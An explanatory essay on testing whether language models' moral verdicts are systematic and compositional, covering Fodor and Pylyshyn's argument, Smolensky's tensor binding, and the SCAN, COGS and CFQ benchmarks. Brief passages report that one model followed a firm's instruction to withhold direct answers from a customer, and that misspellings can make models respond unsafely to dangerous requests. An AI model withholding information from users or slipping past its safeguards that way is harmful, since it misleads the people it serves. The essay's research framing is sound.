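# Testing whether language models' moral judgments generalize systematically and compositionally

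## What systematic and compositional moral judgment means

A language model's moral judgments are systematic if its ability to judge one case comes with the ability to judge structurally related cases. They are compositional if the parts of a case and how they fit together determine the judgment of the whole. Both ideas come from the study of language and thought. Researchers test for them in ethics by comparing a model's answers with one another.

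If a model reads *Ana lied to Ben about the car she sold him* and is asked whether Ana acted wrongly, its answer is its verdict. A verdict can also be a rating or a choice between options. The sentence can be changed in several ways. Swapping the two people gives *Ben lied to Ana about the car he sold her*, which makes Ben the agent, who performs the act, and Ana the patient, who undergoes it. Another change replaces the act with a narrower kind of the same act. Lying includes lying in a sale, which in turn includes hiding a brake fault behind a false assurance. This relation between a kind of act and a narrower kind that falls under it is act subsumption. A seller who merely keeps quiet about the brakes is a harder case, since many people would not call silence a lie. A third change adds a second act, as in *Ana lied to Ben about the car, then repaid him*. A model may have seen many lies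 and many repayments in its training text without ever seeing that pair.

### The definitions, applied to Ana and Ben

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that no native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might be able to say only one of them, because a person can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the native speaker's ability systematicity, and used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. If a model's moral judgment is systematic and it can judge Ana's lie to Ben, it can also judge Ben's lie to Ana. The two verdicts need not be equally severe, and perhaps shouldn't be if Ana is a car dealer and Ben is seventeen. But a systematic model would not judge one lie sensibly and be confused about who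 deceived whom in the other.

Some reshuffled sentences, such as *the car lied to Ana*, make no sense, so no one has to judge them morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) raises a similar worry about language, noting that it is unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch".

Compositionality is a claim about what fixes the answer. In language, it is the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. For morals, put value in place of meaning and write *v* for the value of an act:

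*v*(lied, then repaid) = *f*(*v*(lied), *v*(repaid), order)

Here *f* is a fixed rule of combination, but the principle doesn't specify which one. The simplest candidate is additivity, on which the value of a combination is the sum of the values its parts have alone. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports that leading models' judgments of people described by two acts follow their judgments of the single acts, though not by simple addition. Any such *f* must give the same verdict on two cases with the same structure and equally valued parts. If a model rates a lie about the brakes and a lie about the steering as equally bad, it must also rate them as equally bad when repayment follows. It may rate *Ana repaid Ben, then lied to him* differently from a lie followed by repayment, because order is part of the structure.

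Whether ethics follows any such rule is a separate dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends the principle to road signs and maps, provided that their parts and the way they combine can be specified. This is harder to do for a moral case. For example, it is unclear whether the sale is part of Ana's wrongdoing or only its setting.

Compositional judgment would explain systematic judgment, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that systematic behavior does not entail compositionality. A model might judge Ben by comparing his whole sentence with Ana's, without breaking either into parts.

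Productivity is the ability to handle an unlimited range of new cases. A productive judge could handle *Ana lied to Ben about the car because Ben's brother had lied to her about it first*, and longer sentences with more such clauses. Compositional generalization, which is narrower and easier to test, is the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts that the model learned in other combinations. For example, a model with this ability that was trained on lies nobody made amends for, and on repayments for broken windows, would correctly judge a lie followed by a repayment. A strict test requires knowing what the training text contained, and outsiders seldom know that for commercial models.

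Act subsumption does not quite belong with these properties. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that having a handle is a fact about cups, not a part of the concept *cup* in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". Similarly, *Ana told Ben the brakes were sound* does not contain the word "lie" or anything that means it. A model has to work out that the assurance was false, that Ana knew this, and that such an assurance counts as lying before it can apply its verdict on lying to the case. A model may fail here simply because it lacks information about brakes.

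### Testing by changing one thing

To see how a model's moral verdicts relate to one another, a tester changes one feature of a description and compares the verdicts on the two versions, which are called a minimal pair. In an invariance test, the change is morally irrelevant, so the verdict should stay the same. In a covariance test, the change matters morally, and the verdict should change in a predicted way.

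Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted both kinds of test from software engineering, calling them the "invariance test" and the "directional expectation test". They applied the tests to programs that classify text as positive or negative. Changing a place name in a tweet about an airline should not alter the result, but it did in 6 to 21 percent of cases, depending on which of five systems they tested. Adding "You are lame" should not make the result more positive. Nobody has to label the tweets beforehand, because each test only compares a system's answers with each other. This makes the tests very useful for ethics, which has no agreed set of correct answers.

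For Ana and Ben, the tests look like this:

| Change to the description | Question | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| The car is blue instead of red | Did Ana act wrongly? | Stay the same |
| Ana and Ben trade places throughout | Did Ana act wrongly? | Go from yes to no |
| Ana and Ben trade places throughout | Did the seller act wrongly? | Stay the same |
| The lie concerns failing brakes instead of a worn seat | How wrong was the lie? | Become no milder |
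| Ana later repays Ben | How badly did Ana behave overall? | Become no harsher |

The swap appears twice because it tests different things depending on the question. If the question is about Ana by name, the model's judgment should reflect that she is now the victim, but if it is about the seller, the judgment should not depend on the seller's name.

Every row assumes something about morality, some more than others. Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption about the paint. The repayment row needs more care, because a strict moralist can hold that paying Ben back leaves the lie just as wrong. That is why the question is about Ana's conduct overall and the prediction is weak. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) keeps the assumption small by varying a single quantity, such as the size of a harm. As the stakes rise, a model's verdict may stay the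 same or flip at some threshold, and the paper counts it as a fault only if the verdict flips back.

Neither kind of test is enough alone. A model that gave the same boilerplate about every case would pass every invariance test, a weakness that Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) concede in their own method in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Covariance tests would expose such a model.

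The way a tester collects verdicts also limits what a test can detect. Yes-or-no answers are easy to score, but if a model calls both the brake lie and the seat lie wrong, they don't show which it ranks as worse. A rating, say from 1 to 7, can detect smaller differences. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) used both formats. Positive emotions raised the models' ratings of how acceptable an act was, negative ones lowered them, and the effect reversed up to 20 percent of the yes-or-no verdicts. A forced choice, such as picking the worse of two acts, ranks cases finely but doesn't show whether the model would condemn either. Forced-choice answers can also be unstable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case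 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

### Right, popular, stable, or fitting

Suppose again that a model condemns Ana. We can ask whether its verdict is right, whether most people agree with it, whether the model would give the same answer if asked again, and whether the answer fits its verdicts on Ben's lie, on lying in general, and on Ana after she has repaid the money. These are separate questions, but evaluations often blur them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations of models' ethical abilities from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 52 compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Consistency was tested in 28, but this category includes both repeated questions and similar scenarios, so it mixes stability with fit. Only 10 checked whether a verdict fell within reasonable bounds.

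Agreement with people is therefore often used as a substitute for correctness. Snoswell and colleagues think it is a poor one, because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity. They add that pooling many people's judgments is likely to produce an inconsistent set. So a model could agree with the majority on every case and still give verdicts that are inconsistent with each other.

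The other questions can also have different answers for the same model. A model that always condemns Ana's lie and always excuses Ben's identical one is perfectly stable, but its verdicts don't fit together. If a model excuses every lie told in a car sale, its verdicts fit together but are wrong. Stability also sets a baseline for judging fit. A model's noise floor is the rate at which it changes its verdict when a tester repeats the identical question. Mismatches like the one between Ana's case and Ben's are weak evidence of poor fit unless they occur more often than that.

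Libert and colleagues report a case in which two models disagree while each stays fairly coherent. They cast models as an assistant at a financial firm that prefers to send customers to its online privacy policy, and added a customer who clearly wants a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the firm's instruction 85 to 90 percent of the time. The two models scored 0.81 and 0.80, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines stability with three other structural properties and does not reward either choice about disclosure.

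### Why fit matters for untested cases

No test set covers every case a model will meet. The data sets that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed range from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whom a runaway tram will hit. Even the larger figure is small compared with the number of cases that a few hundred acts can produce. The benchmark in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* tests 160 profiles, but its 229 acts yield 26,106 possible pairs and nearly two million possible triples, even without varying who did what to whom.

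Confidence about untested cases has to rest on inference from tested ones, and that inference is only as good as the links between the verdicts. If a model's verdict on lying reliably carries over to lies in sales, and its verdict on Ana to Ben, a few hundred tested cases bear on millions of others. If its verdicts are independent of one another, each test is evidence only about the case tested. Libert and colleagues similarly argue that a model's good behavior in a sample may not represent its behavior in use unless its verdicts stay the same under irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. Their results also suggest that fit can vary widely between scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in a scenario about a chemical spill and 0.21 in the one about the financial firm. Three scenarios are a small sample, but that gap makes it unsafe to assume that coherence about car sales extends to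 hospital wards.

A second reason to care about fit concerns why a model gives the verdicts it does. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, centers on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

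A model that condemns Ana only because condemnation tends to follow the word "lied" judges her sentence correctly. But it will also condemn a husband who lies to his wife to keep her party a surprise, and it may miss the false assurance about the brakes. Correct answers to well-known test questions do little to distinguish the two kinds of model, since both were probably trained on the questions and the published commentary. The roadmap therefore calls for new questions with details that testers can vary, to check that the verdict changes with the surprise party but not with the day of the week. It argues that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

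*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack competence if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that researchers would do better to study the outputs and treat that question separately. Structural tests are compatible with this approach because they need only the models' verdicts. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that researchers have overstated the evidence against models. When leading models wrote rubrics for analyzing moral cases, they captured 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written rubrics. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a given case, but it does not settle whether a model that lists deceit as a consideration against Ana will give it the same weight against Ben.

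## The argument from systematicity against neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn made their case for systematicity in order to attack connectionism, a program that tries to explain the mind with networks of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. Today's language models are networks of this general kind, though vastly larger. The argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ana lied to Ben can also think that Ben lied to Ana.
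2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it. The thought that Ana lied to Ben contains symbols for Ana, Ben and lying, and the reverse thought needs only those same symbols.
4. A network does not have to represent thoughts with parts like these, so the fact that a mind is a network does not explain why it is systematic.
5. At best, then, a network implements a symbol system, as a circuit board implements a program, and the symbols do the explaining.

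An older argument for symbols started from the productivity of thought, the apparently unlimited capacity to think new thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the argument was sound, but connectionists could reject it by denying that human abilities are unlimited. Systematicity is harder to deny because it concerns short, ordinary sentences.

### Parts and connections

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated what symbol systems have that networks lack by comparing two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The longer expression contains the shorter one, so a single rule covers every pair of statements, including pairs the machine has never processed. The network has one unit that stands for "A and B", with a connection to another that stands for "A". These labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would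 not change how the network runs. The connection does not require a similar one from "C and D" to "C", so the design allows for a mind that draws such inferences only from premises with an odd number of parts.

Finer-grained units don't by themselves make a network systematic. One connectionist proposal used features that combine a person with a role. On that scheme, "Ana as liar" and "Ana as victim" are two unrelated features, and a network could have either without the other. A designer could always include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this merely stipulates systematicity. If nature produces only systematic minds, a theory has to explain what mechanism ensures this.

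### A language of four sentences

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a small example to show the difference between behaving systematically and explaining that behavior. A population of minds has a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. We can read *a* as Ana, *b* as Ben and *R* as "lied to", if we allow that people can lie to themselves. A four-row lookup table that pairs each sentence with its meaning would handle this language perfectly, and may even be the most efficient way to store such a small language.

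But nothing about the table explains why all four sentences are there. If someone deletes the row for bRa, the other three work as before. A table can hold any of the 16 possible selections from four sentences, counting the empty one.

Now suppose the minds have a symbol for each name, a symbol for *R*, and a rule that any name followed by *R* and any name makes a sentence. Removing *b* loses three sentences, and removing *R* loses all of them, but removing a symbol never loses only bRa. Only 4 of the 16 selections are possible: the full set, aRa alone, bRb alone, and nothing. If every mind in the population had the full set, that would be unsurprising given the rule, but a coincidence on the table account.

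Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the 1988 dispute was never about whether a network could behave systematically. They also concede that the minds in the example might store their language as a list. Even so, a theory would need a level of description that shows the pattern, and a list of four unanalyzed items doesn't.

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge a weakness in this defense of symbols, which is that symbol systems can have gaps too. A rule that allows only Ana in the first position yields aRa and aRb, so the system can't represent Ben lying to anyone. They answer that such a rule is strictly more complex, since someone has to add the restriction and would need a reason to, and that a symbol system is therefore systematic by default. Not everyone found that satisfying, and Goodale and Mascarenhas cite work by Phillips and Wilson that uses category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics,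 to determine which symbolic theories must be systematic.

If the argument is about what each design does by default, it compares how much we have to add to each one to get the pattern we observe. Symbolic systems clearly need less added than lookup tables do. Whether they also need less than a given neural network depends on how that network represents things.

### How systematic people are

According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), critics of the 1988 paper have usually replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn either underestimated how systematic specialized networks can be or overestimated how systematic people are. There is decent evidence for the second reply. For example, people's knowledge of the world affects whether they accept an argument as logically valid, although validity depends only on form. Language models show the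 same bias. Griffiths and colleagues also report that people learning artificial rules use shortcuts that a purely symbolic model doesn't capture.

Fodor and Pylyshyn hedged this premise themselves. They said it was uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and gave idioms as exceptions, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "kicked the bucket". They extended the premise to animals largely by betting that few animals could learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They made an exception for stimuli such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognize as an unanalyzed whole.

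The usual defense distinguishes competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its use on a given occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that someone who has had an unpleasant experience with a man named Bill may react differently to a sentence about Bill without any gap in their grasp of English. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to refute, since a defender can attribute almost any lapse to performance. Defenders of neural networks can also use it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of networks' failures on long inputs may likewise reflect memory limits.

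The evidence about shortcuts and biased reasoning is compatible with a modest version of the premise that human thought is systematic. People who understand "Ann lied to Bob" also understand "Bob lied to Ann", and that ability still needs an explanation.

### Binding people to roles inside a network

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to a different step in the 1988 argument, the assumption that connectionism does without structured representations. They replied that connectionists had made many attempts to build such representations. The best known is Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

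Smolensky's method lets a network do role binding, which means representing which person fills which role. The network represents each person (a "filler") and each role as a pattern of activity, written as a list of numbers. It binds a person to a role by multiplying every number in the person's pattern by every number in the role's pattern, which gives the tensor product of the two. It represents a whole event by adding up the bindings.

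Here is a small case. Let Ana be (1, 2) and Ben (3, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). Multiplying Ana's two numbers by the agent role's two numbers gives four products, which become the activity of four units:

| What the network represents | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben as patient | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
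| **Ana lied to Ben** (sum of the two rows above) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben as agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana as patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Ben lied to Ana** (sum of the two rows above) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two events have different patterns, although they involve the same people and roles. (The lie itself is left out to keep the numbers small. Including it would take a third role and longer role patterns.)

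The network can also recover who did what. To find the agent in the pattern for *Ana lied to Ben*, it multiplies units 1 and 2 by the agent role's numbers and adds the results, then does the same with units 3 and 4. The first pair gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the second gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Together these give (2, 4), which is twice Ana's pattern because of the size of the role pattern, so dividing by 2 gives Ana's pattern, (1, 2). The same steps with the patient role give (6, 2), and half of that is Ben's pattern.

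Recovery is exact because the two role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives zero. If the patient role were instead (1, 0), which overlaps with the agent role, the pattern for *Ana lied to Ben* would be (4, 1, 3, 2). The same procedure for finding the agent would then return (2.5, 2.5), which is Ana plus half of Ben. Smolensky calls this intrusion, and it illustrates how a network's representation of the liar could partly include the person lied to.

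A network can cancel the overlap by using a different set of multipliers, as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others. In this case the multipliers are (0, 1), which again return exactly (1, 2). When a network has too many roles to meet that condition, some intrusion is unavoidable, but it shrinks as the patterns get longer. By Smolensky's formula, two random role patterns produce an average intrusion of about 8 percent if each has 100 numbers, and below 1 percent if each has 10,000.

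So a network can represent both lies with the same parts and the same operation, and a network that binds roles this way can represent the second thought once it can represent the first. This may not answer the 1988 argument, which *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the dispute, presents as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it isn't an alternative to one.

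Smolensky thought a position between the two was possible. He agreed that a network must represent linguistic structures faithfully, but wanted it to process them by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel instead of applying symbolic rules one at a time. He wrote that merely implementing a symbolic system in a network might make the system faster and more tolerant of hardware faults, but it would be "just as brittle".

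In a 1990 reply to Smolensky, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that showing that a network can be systematic is not enough, because systematicity has to follow as a matter of law from its kind of architecture. Part of the disagreement was over whether Smolensky's patterns have real parts. The written sentence *Ana lied to Ben* contains the word "Ana", but none of the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1 belongs to Ana alone. Defenders of symbols took this to show that Ana is not a constituent of the pattern in the required sense, while Smolensky's supporters thought it showed that the network was doing something other than implementing a symbol system.

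The demand for a law seems fair for a theory of all human minds, but less clearly so for a particular network, where it may be enough to know that the network binds roles reliably. Other designs followed Smolensky's, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

### Where the dispute stands

Two recent papers argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge remains unanswered. Both respond to 2023 work in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small network on many artificial languages and claimed to have answered the challenge. Both papers found that the network made unsystematic errors, but they set different standards for success.

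Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, point out that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict the 1988 argument, which set no limit on what networks can implement, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. On this view, learning could be the missing mechanism. Goodale and Mascarenhas set a stricter standard. They argue that even if Lake and Baroni's network had matched people perfectly, it would not have met the challenge, because its designers never said how the training guarantees or explains systematic behavior.

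Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with generic architectures neither behave systematically nor explain how a mind could be systematic by nature. The claim about behavior goes well beyond their data. They tested small networks trained for a single family of tasks, and the results are good evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim but weak evidence about large language models. The claim about explanation doesn't depend on any one experiment.

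Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, discuss large language models and conclude that the gap between networks and people is "smaller than ever before". They note that about 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure not found in any sentence in its training data. A model that had only memorized sentences could not produce these. They also concede that odd gaps remain, such as when a misspelling or a change in capitalization leads a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

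Griffiths and colleagues explain the progress using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps and representations it uses to solve it. They propose that symbols describe the problem and networks describe the steps. The networks that behave most systematically all learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. A network trained on English would then treat aRb and bRa alike because English does and because its training rewarded matching English.

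Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have accepted this division of labor, because they took symbols to be physical structures in the brain whose arrangement causes behavior. Goodale and Mascarenhas may be closer to Griffiths and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest, since they ask only for some level of analysis at which systematicity makes sense. They still disagree about whether "it learned from systematic data" is a good enough explanation. It explains why a network would come to approximate the pattern, but not why the approximation would have no gaps, and Griffiths and colleagues themselves say that networks approximate symbolic systems without perfectly reproducing them.

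Neither side thinks that behavior alone can settle how a network works. Griffiths and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined how a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers traced this ability to a group of components that detect the repeated name and suppress it. The mechanism is real and partly modular, but small changes in syntax can break it. Someone who saw only the correct answers might have concluded that the model had a general understanding of givers and receivers.

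### From thoughts to verdicts

The 1988 argument is about the ability to have a thought, but a moral verdict also requires evaluating what the thought describes. A model could represent *Ben lied to Ana* correctly and still excuse Ben because it judges men more leniently. Tensor products would keep the agent and the patient distinct, but they would not prevent this bias. An unsystematic pair of verdicts can therefore come from confusing who did what or from treating people unequally even when their roles are represented correctly.

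A systematic set of verdicts can also have more than one explanation. Suppose a tester uses 50 names and 20 verbs of deception to form all 49,000 sentences in which one person deceives another, asks who acted wrongly in each, and finds that the model always blames the deceiver. The model is unlikely to have stored 49,000 separate verdicts, so the result is good evidence against a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the model has a rule about deceivers. If every sentence has the form *Ana lied to Ben*, a model that always blames the first person named will also get a perfect score, but it will wrongly blame Ben in *Ben was lied to by Ana*.

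Adding sentences of that form would expose this shortcut, but there are others, and testers can rule out only the ones they think of. A behavioral test can therefore show that a model's verdicts are systematic over the cases tested, but not that they have to stay systematic, which depends on what produces them. The more varied the cases, the better the grounds for expecting systematic verdicts elsewhere. Woydt and colleagues accept either direct inspection of a network's internal representations or broad trials on cases unlike those it was trained on as evidence of compositional ability. Such trials are still behavioral, so they reduce the uncertainty without removing it.

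Woydt and colleagues also distinguish errors caused by consistently applying a wrong assumption from erratic glitches. The model that blames whoever comes first applies its wrong assumption consistently, so a tester who works out the assumption can predict which untested sentences the model will get wrong. If a model instead blames Ben for no discernible reason in 1 sentence out of 500, a tester can estimate how often it will fail, but not which sentences it will get wrong.

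## How networks have done on tests of compositional generalization

Researchers have tested networks on artificial languages and simple English, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument did not predict how any particular network would behave. Most of these tests share a design that Fu and Liu (2026) state formally in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. Every item combines basic parts according to a rule. Researchers train a network on some combinations and test it on others, but every part and rule in the test also appears in the training data. For example, a network that has learned to follow "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should be able to follow "jump twice and turn left", and an unfamiliar word can't explain a failure because every word appeared in training.

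### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk after turn left" becomes LTURN WALK. Each command has one correct translation, which follows from a few rules. For instance, the translation of "x after y" is the translation of y followed by the translation of x.

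Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for language. When they held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best network translated 99.8 percent of the held-out commands correctly. A random split is an easy test, though, because nearly every phrase in a held-out command also appears in some training command.

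They then chose systematically which commands to leave out of training. In one experiment, the training data contained "jump" only as a one-word command, along with all the combinations of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2 percent of the "jump" combinations right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best network got 90.3 percent right, probably because "walk left" also requires the action LTURN. The networks had therefore seen LTURN in many sequences, whereas they had seen JUMP only by itself. *Jump to better conclusions*, a 2018 response to the paper, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

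Networks got better at combining "jump" with other words as they trained on more "jump" combinations. A network trained on 8 combinations got 38.3 percent of the others right, and one trained on 32 got 88.4 percent. Even successful networks had odd gaps. One could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

### COGS and CFQ

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought the test closer to English and to the question of who did what to whom. The network translates a sentence into a formula that labels each participant's role. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula labels the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In training, the word "hedgehog" appears only as a subject. The test then uses it as an object, in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". This is much like moving Ana from the role of liar to that of victim.

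COGS tests 21 kinds of gap between training and test sentences. The first networks tested on it scored 96 to 99 percent on ordinary test sentences but averaged only 16 to 35 percent on the gaps, depending on the network's design. Almost all their successes were in lexical generalization, which means handling a familiar word in a familiar structure where that word hasn't appeared before. They scored at or near zero on structural generalization, which requires handling new structures, such as a longer chain of "Emma said that Noah knew that..." than any in training.

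Some of the difficulty came from the scoring. A COGS answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly, and *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of how the formulas are written greatly affected scores. A network could therefore fail because of the notation, even if it had correctly identified who did what in the sentence.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a network has to turn into database queries. A program generated the questions and recorded every rule it used. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules atoms and combinations of them compounds. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" is a new compound of familiar atoms.

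This record lets them measure how much the compounds in a training set differ from those in a test set. Leaving out a step that weights the compounds, their measure is

compound divergence = 1 − Σ *p*^0.1 × *q*^0.9

where *p* is a compound's share of the training set, *q* is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compounds in common. Because the exponent on *p* is so small, it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one makes up 90 percent of the test set. If it makes up 10 percent of the training set, the divergence is only 0.15, but if it is absent from training, the divergence is 0.87.

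Keysers and colleagues built training and test sets with nearly equal shares of each atom but a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three standard networks failed to generalize, and accuracy tended to fall as divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same pattern for networks designed for compositional generalization. Kim and Linzen objected that a CFQ split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, which makes a low score hard to interpret.

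### Training a network to combine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training instead of the network. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own miniature language. In each episode, the network read some examples and had to answer new queries. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, the network couldn't rely on memorized meanings and had to learn how to work them out from the examples. They call this method meta-learning for compositionality.

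Here is an item of the kind they used, with nonsense words that stand for colored circles or for operations on them:

| Example | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | pink |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

"Fep" repeats the preceding color three times. "Blicket" puts the first color on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. "Zup" means pink and appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. "Zup fep" should therefore produce pink pink pink.

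A harder query is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The part before "kiki" gives red pink red, and the part after it gives pink pink pink. "Kiki" then puts the second part first, so the answer is pink pink pink red pink red. (Further examples in the real task show that "kiki" applies last.)

On ten queries of this kind, 25 people gave the correct answer 80.7 percent of the time. The network, which Lake and Baroni had also trained to imitate typical human errors, averaged 82.4 percent. In its best run, it answered every query correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. A version of the method got 99.8 percent of SCAN's "jump" combinations right, and 99.1 percent on COGS's lexical gaps. But it failed on every SCAN command that was longer than those in training and on all of COGS's new structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the method does not automatically produce kinds of generalization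 that the network hasn't been trained on.

Goodale and Mascarenhas re-tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on rule-following answers and described as perfectly systematic. They kept the original examples, generated 100 random queries, and ran each one with every possible assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

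The network answered the harder query above correctly under 46 percent of the assignments, although it had handled "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which has the same structure. Another 24 percent of its answers would be correct if the words were grouped differently, so a lenient marker might give it 70 percent. It's harder to excuse the gap between its 62 percent accuracy when "zup" meant green and its 16 percent accuracy when "zup" meant yellow.

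The network also depended heavily on the range of rules it had practiced. In training, rules could produce between 2 and 8 circles. The network could not learn a rule that repeated a color nine times, or even one that repeated it once, which only requires giving the word's own color. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those rules either. They did not test people on the new queries, but they strongly suspect that people would do better.

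The network was small and specialized, with about 1.4 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), eight words and six colors, so its results give little evidence about large pretrained models, which have billions of parameters. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to combine rules from examples in a prompt also emerges in models trained on ordinary text. But GPT-4 got only 58 percent on Lake and Baroni's task, so broad training did not guarantee success in 2023. The re-test is more useful as a warning about testing, because a network that scored perfectly on ten queries failed completely on a quarter of the queries that someone else built from the same parts.

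### Newer models on the old benchmarks

Fu and Liu (2026) report results on these benchmarks for two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, after further training on each benchmark's training data. The table gives the best accuracy for each, in percent. A dash means the source reports no score for that test.

| Test | First networks | Meta-learning (2023) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
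| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 1.2 | 99.8 | – | – |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 90.3 | – | 71.5 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 20.8 | 0 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| COGS | 35 | 99.1 lexical, 0 structural | 83.9 | 83.2 |

On CFQ's high-divergence splits, the two models averaged 83.9 and 80.8 percent. So COGS and CFQ have become much easier, while SCAN's longer sequences are still hard for models of this size. Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so we can't tell from these scores how well the best current systems would do.

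Fu and Liu also compared two ways of training. Models that learned by imitating correct answers word by word often repeated patterns from the training data when they got new combinations wrong. Rewarding models for the finished answer made this less common and improved accuracy, usually by a few points.

### Getting the right answer without combining anything

Results for pretrained models are harder to interpret because the models may have already seen the test combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage and propose a test that needs no held-out combinations. They show a model 16 four-letter strings, each paired with a four-by-four grid of symbols, and ask it to write a program that produces the grids from the strings. Each letter controls four cells of the grid, so the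 program can use just eight entries, one for each possible letter, or it can list all 16 pairs. The score runs from 0 for a full list to 100 for the most compact correct program.

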